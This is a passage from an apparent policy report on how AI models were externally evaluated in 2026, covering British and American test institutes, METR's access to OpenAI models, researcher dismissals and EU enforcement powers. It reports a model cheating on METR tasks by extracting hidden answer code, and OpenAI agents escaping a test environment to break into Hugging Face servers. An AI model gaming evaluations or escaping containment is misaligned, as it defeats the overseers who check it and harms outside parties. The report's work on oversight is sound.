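Britain's AISI has also continued to publish test results for named American models. Digital Today reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded at 71.4 per cent of AISI's hardest cybersecurity tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack on the simulated network in two of ten attempts. It failed, as every other model had, in a second simulation based on industrial control systems. CAISI had stopped publishing findings of this kind.

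In July 2026, while the American pause was in force, AISI issued its first public analysis of how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones in cyberattacks. *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, reported that the gap had narrowed that year (Clark, 2026). AISI also said it planned to test Kimi K3 the same way once Moonshot released the model's weights.

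British ministers may find it easier to publish test results because the strongest models are not British. A bad result for GPT-5.5 does not embarrass a national champion or complicate a quarrel between the government and a company. But the lack of leading British models also leaves AISI dependent on foreign companies for access before release, and on a partner in Washington that may not share what it learns.

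The partnership has so far survived turnover of officials on both sides. When the joint report on Kimi K3 appeared, neither of the ministers who signed the memorandum was still in office, and CAISI's director had resigned three days earlier. The two governments had said in 2024 that they intended to run a joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, and this test was one. Having a British partner may have made it easier for CAISI to publish in July, since Britain could have released its own results anyway. However, CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 during the pause without a British partner, which counts against that explanation.

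### The international network

The two governments had also agreed to build similar links with other countries. In November 2024 their institutes and those of several other governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members use it to compare testing methods, but it has no power to inspect anything. It has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the American institute did.

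The network survived the renaming and continued at least some of its work. By spring 2026 it had published a list of key practices and open questions for measuring AI systems. NIST's news items from then until early December include nothing newer from the network. This technical work seems reasonable, because governments can't rely on each other's tests until someone settles questions such as how many attempts a model gets at a task. If one institute allows ten attempts and another allows a hundred, their results will differ even if the model is the same.

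American membership has become awkward. According to NIST, one of CAISI's tasks is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Yet its representatives are supposed to agree on measurements with foreign officials who might use them to write rules. The representatives can still agree on how to run a test, but they have a reason to avoid saying what result would count as dangerous.

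### Changed directors or changed policy

The order of events in 2026 makes it possible to separate the effect of replacing the director from that of changing the policy:

| Date in 2026 | Head of the US centre | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early May | Fall | A public report on DeepSeek V4 Pro and agreements with three more companies |
| June | Fall | Officials order a pause in public reports |
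| 23 July | Raman, acting | A joint public report on Kimi K3 |
| November | Raman, acting | Testing work continues; public reports on models have stopped |

Fall was director both when CAISI published in May and when it received the order to pause in June, so a change of director cannot explain the pause. Raman oversaw a public report within three days of taking over, so the vacancy did not immediately prevent publication. The decision to pause came from above the director, and a permanent appointee would probably have received the same order.

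The growing ability of models to carry out cyberattacks and the victory of the officials who wanted security agencies to handle the matter are more likely causes of the pause than changes of personnel. A change of president does not explain it by itself, because CAISI published reports on models for months under Trump, and he and Lutnick were in office both before and after it stopped. Changes among the president's advisers may have contributed. David Sacks, who had led AI policy, stepped down earlier in the year. Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reports that Sriram Krishnan, another senior adviser, announced his departure on 6 June, but Trump had signed the executive order four days earlier.

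The change of president in 2025 had wider but less dramatic effects. The centre got a new name and new aims, and its public reports focused more on China. It also came under people who were willing to drop a director because of where he had worked. The turnover of directors also did damage, though this is harder to measure. A director who expects to last three months has little time to build trust with companies or to defend the staff in an argument with the White House. Later candidates may also have concluded from Burns's removal that their former employers matter more than their qualifications.

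The agreements have done surprisingly well on the first of the four tests, given that they bind almost no one. Neither government has renounced the US-British memorandum, and no party is reported to have renounced the company agreements. However, CAISI rewrote the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements without publishing the new versions, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the original terms remain. Access has done even better, since three more companies agreed to pre-deployment testing in May 2026. All of them can still refuse, and the executive order gives them other agencies to deal with.

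In the American arrangement, reporting to the public broke down, but CAISI's testers were still to send their findings to other parts of the government. Under a treaty with several parties, a chief monitor who reported to only one of them would have failed the reporting test. In the American case, the tested companies and the government may both be content, and the public was never promised reports. The British institute passes the test, judging by its reports on American models.

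It is almost impossible to judge whether CAISI's findings are accepted while they remain secret. The Commerce Department may have relied on the centre's work when it acted against Anthropic in June, or may have ignored it. The best public sign of acceptance is that OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This is some evidence because OpenAI is one of the companies the centre tests, but a company may also have reason to like an evaluator that keeps its results secret.

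## AI evaluation by company consent and by law

AI companies let private evaluators, as well as the government institutes, test their models. Private evaluators have no government backing, so they see unreleased models only if the company agrees, and on terms it accepts. By contrast, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand access to a model under the EU's AI Act and to fine a company that refuses.

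### How a private evaluator gets in

The best-known private evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. In 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Its staff later wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should call this an audit. They had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to share their findings outside the companies. The companies had not formally agreed to consider the findings before releasing the models.

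Access had improved by June 2026, when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR (2026), OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning, and answered a questionnaire about risks.

METR can also test a model without permission once the public can use it. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, and three of them, all on Chinese models, had no company involvement. But METR cannot examine unreleased models, training records or incidents inside a company this way. It thinks these are increasingly important, because training might teach a model to hide its misbehaviour rather than stop misbehaving, and an outsider who only sends the model questions could not tell the difference.

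Most arrangements cover one model or a few weeks' work, so a company that wants to be rid of an evaluator can usually decline to arrange the next one without breaking an agreement. The excluded evaluator can complain in public, but it has no governing body that could order the company to let it back in.

METR is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though it accepts large amounts of free use of their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A company therefore could not threaten METR's income as the United States threatened the OPCW's, but it could still withhold access, which donors cannot replace.

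METR also changed its own leadership in April 2024, when Emma Abele became executive director and Beth Barnes moved to head of research. METR published evaluations of two more OpenAI models that August and September, so it evidently kept its access after the change. But Barnes, its founder, stayed at METR, and companies might trust an evaluator less if its founder left entirely.

### Judgement, and permission to publish

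A new chief monitor at METR would inherit a good deal of discretion, as the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

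| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it published all three figures and said that none was robust. It relied on other test scores and the general trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A successor who published only the first or only the last figure would have given readers a very different idea of the model without reporting anything false.

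OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's account before METR published it. They had an informal understanding with METR that they would check for confidential material and leave the conclusions alone, and METR reported making no changes that it considered a problem. But the agreement allowed OpenAI to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat its work as robust formal oversight. It also thought it was very reasonable for a company to want to check for trade secrets, and that looser arrangements were a good way to learn how to evaluate.

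The informal understanding is the part most vulnerable to turnover. Like the two days' notice in the storehouse example, it depends on particular people remembering what they agreed, in this case people at OpenAI. A new head of communications who read only the contract would find a right of approval without the informally agreed limit.

The terms can also become stricter. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents in summer 2026. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which the company could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they were not free to disclose anything the company removed, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, though they expected future evaluations to be more open. Companies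 have reason to be cautious, since an evaluator who has seen the inside of one laboratory may visit a rival's next.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood examine its internal records of the incident. The researchers had two days on site at first and six in total, and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they considered less reliable than people. With so little time, they needed help finding the evidence from Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher and the company's main technical contact for the investigation.

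The evaluators published their report in late August. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators much wider access. Around the beginning of October the company dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

The three gave different accounts of why they were fired. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said that talking to METR was his job and that he believed he was fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He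 took this to mean that OpenAI suspected him of leaking trade secrets, which he denied. Wang said she was dismissed over her access to an executive's email. She had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, as reported in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a statement quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI added that each dismissed employee had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

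These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Korbak could have been doing his job and still sent METR something OpenAI's rules did not allow. Wang's account does not involve METR, which fits the company's claim that the matter was wider. But OpenAI has published no evidence, and Korbak says it gave him nothing in writing, so outsiders cannot check whether he broke a rule or whether the rule was clear. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, accepts that the company may have legal and ethical reasons for its silence. He also found that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's record.

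Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make evaluation harder. An evaluator with six days on site depends on employees to mention the log file or failed test that nobody thought to ask about. An employee who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs, at least one of them over contact with an evaluator, may answer questions but volunteer nothing. The three researchers anticipated this in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They urged the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, keep its promise to evaluators, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and keep its researchers' dialogue with outsiders open. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations, though Mowshowitz observed that it would have said so whether or not it meant to act on them.

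David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to the news site Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to. The two departures were like a storehouse losing, at about the same time, the official who prepared its declaration and the official who showed the inspectors around.

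OpenAI had changed its safety officials often before this. Its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, began work in late 2023 under Aleksander Mądry. The company reassigned him in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down the following spring. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI then moved oversight to a committee whose leaders serve one-year terms, to balance continuity with fresh views. ABACC also changes its secretary every year, but ABACC answers to two governments, while OpenAI's committee is part of the company it oversees.

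### Outside evaluation after October

METR published its summary of the monitoring review on 22 October, about three weeks after the dismissals. Its publication is weak evidence that evaluation continued, because the evaluators had finished their work on 11 August. The agreements with METR and three other evaluators that OpenAI announced on 16 November are much better evidence.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Known terms |
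|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to, and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |
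| METR | Alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering evaluators some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it would give its independent view to the public as well as to the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has written protocols on dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication, which should be easier for a newcomer to inherit than an understanding between colleagues.

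Altman had promised evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected most to OpenAI's control over who joins some of the teams and whom they may interview. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the article's descriptions of the terms come largely from the announcements.

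The choice of interviewees matters for the same reason as the choice of drums. Suppose 30 employees work on a system, 3 of them know about a serious fault, and the evaluators interview 5. If the evaluators choose at random, they have about a 43 per cent chance of interviewing at least one of the 3. If the company chooses, the chance could be 100 per cent or zero, and the evaluators couldn't tell which. The interviews could still be useful, since a company acting in good faith might well pick better-informed people than chance would, but their value would depend on the good faith that the evaluators are supposed to be checking.

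It is hard to say whether the dismissals caused the shortfall. Altman made the promise and was still chief executive when the company delivered less, so a change of chief executive cannot explain it. The three researchers would presumably have argued inside the company for wider access, and their absence may have weakened the case for it. OpenAI might equally have found, once its lawyers began drafting, that giving outsiders the same access as an employee would risk its trade secrets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noticed that the company presented the agreements as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and did not mention Altman's. He praised the choice of evaluators and hoped the pilot would lead to something closer to the original promise.

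Outside pressure had also grown. California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging about 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The evaluations may therefore have survived the loss of their strongest internal supporters because regulators, courts and the public were watching. If so, they would lose that protection if attention moved elsewhere.

### A promise that changed while the leaders stayed

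Anthropic weakened a more basic commitment in February 2026 without any comparable turnover. Dario Amodei was chief executive before and after the change. Since 2023, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. The new version dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the reasoning to Time magazine. He argued that if one company stopped while its competitors carried on, nobody would be safer and less careful developers would lead the field. The argument is serious if the others really would continue, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors. Since then, competitors had begun moving faster, and governments had done little to restrain any of the companies.

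Critics reply that a promise to pause is needed precisely when competitors do not pause. A promise that lapses in that situation restrains a company only when it has little to lose by pausing. In a statement in November 2026, organised by the Center for AI Safety, signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers cited the February decision and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of the new policy, told Time he feared that without firm thresholds, danger could build up gradually with no single moment at which anyone had to raise the alarm.

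Outside checking of Anthropic continued, and may have increased. METR spent three weeks that spring testing the company's internal monitoring, and in May, October and November it published reviews of parts of Anthropic's new risk reports. By September Anthropic had also promised evaluators employee-level access, the pledge that Altman then matched. Over the same period, the commitment behind the reporting shrank. An evaluator can establish that a risk report is accurate, but an alarming finding has no agreed consequence if the company no longer promises to stop at a given level of risk.

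The people who make a voluntary promise can revise it as easily as their successors can. Anthropic only had to publish a new version to change its promise, while a treaty party would have had to persuade the other parties to accept an amendment, or else withdraw.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024, but the Commission's powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may evaluate a model if the company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can request access to the model through its programming interface or by other means, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Under Article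 93, it can then require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. A large company could still decide to refuse and risk the fine, whereas it can refuse METR without penalty.

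The Act may not cover the cases that currently worry people most, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, began in a testing environment. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models, and that some lawyers thought the exemption covered such tests. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. If it does, the EU's courts may have to decide what the exemption covers.

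A new commissioner could not change the duties in the Act or the maximum fines, which only the European Parliament and the member governments together can amend. But nearly all the Commission's powers under these articles are discretionary. A commissioner who wanted good relations with American companies, or with Washington, could prefer informal dialogue, ask for documents again instead of access to the model, or propose a small fine. One who wanted to punish a company to deter others could do the opposite on the same facts. The Commission decides collectively, so the commissioner would need colleagues' support. A company can challenge a fine in court, but a court is unlikely to hear a complaint that the Commission was too lenient.

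The head of the AI Office has less protection than the director-general of the OPCW. The Act treats the office as a function of the Commission, not a separate body, and gives its head no fixed term. A new head could change which models the office examines first, how much evidence it requires before recommending action and how far it relies on outside experts. METR advises the office on methods for assessing loss of control, under a contract that provides a small part of METR's income. A new head might let such contracts lapse and build up the office's own staff, or rely more on contractors and less on staff.

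The Act's one safeguard against a passive head is that a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model it believes poses a serious risk. The Commission does not have to act on the alert, but it would have trouble claiming later that it had not been warned. Public reporting is weaker, because Article 92 does not oblige the Commission to publish what an evaluation finds and the Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets. The Commission's evaluators could therefore have strong access, yet the public could learn less from their evaluation than it did from METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

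### What the Paris Call leaves to its signatories

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web, they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

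The phrase "where appropriate" is constructive ambiguity. The executives who signed may have meant every major release, but a successor could allow testing only of models the company already considers dangerous without violating the text. The promise to share alerts has the same weakness, because each signatory decides which incidents are serious.

The Call could still be useful, because a safety researcher at a signatory company can now cite the chief executive's signature in an argument about whether to invite an evaluator. But Altman's September promise was worded much more firmly, and OpenAI's experience with it suggests how far a company can move from its leader's public commitment in two months.

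### Designs for auditors and inspectors

METR has proposed its own way of evaluating companies from the inside. Evaluators would examine a developer's internal incidents, assess whether its agents could do serious harm without being caught, and measure how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Ideally, they would have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. After an incident, they would also need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full investigation could take weeks or months, whereas the investigation at OpenAI involved six days on site.

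Under this model, METR appoints its own leaders, and no company can dismiss them. But a company can switch to another evaluator or use none, which would have much the same effect as removing its chief monitor. The model therefore protects METR's judgement better than its continued role as evaluator.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, discusses how thorough such audits should be. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, now runs an institute that promotes independent audits. The paper defines four levels of assurance, from an audit of limited length to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Published levels would help with turnover at an evaluator, because a new head who did less checking would have to claim a lower level. They would help less with turnover at the company, because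 its new leaders could choose a lower level next time.

SB 813, a bill that Jerry McNerney introduced in the California Senate in 2025, dealt in more detail with how evaluators are appointed and removed. The state's attorney general would license private bodies to certify AI models, for renewable periods of three years, and could revoke a licence if, for example, a body lost its independence from the industry. Companies would volunteer for certification because it would help to protect them from lawsuits. With several certifiers, checking would continue if one were lost, which is a better provision for succession than most inspection bodies have. But companies could also choose the most lenient certifier. The attorney general is also elected, so a single election could change who grants the licences and how readily they are revoked.

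*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty with inspections. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt superintelligence development, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the computing used to train any one model, and inspectors would check this mainly by tracking specialised chips and how their owners used them. The members would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer.

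A chief monitor would have much more discretion in judging research than in counting chips. Two inspectors who count the chips in the same warehouse should get nearly the same number, so replacing the chief monitor ought to matter little. Whether a piece of research brings superintelligence closer is a judgment on which experts disagree. A new chief monitor could close a laboratory that the last one had approved, and the government concerned would suspect political motives, as Iran did with Grossi. For research, the treaty's members would therefore need to agree in advance on who could overrule or remove the chief monitor, and on what grounds. The OPCW's members had no such rule when they dismissed Bustani. A deputy with full authority to act during a vacancy would matter more here than at the IAEA, because five months without a decision is a long time in AI research.
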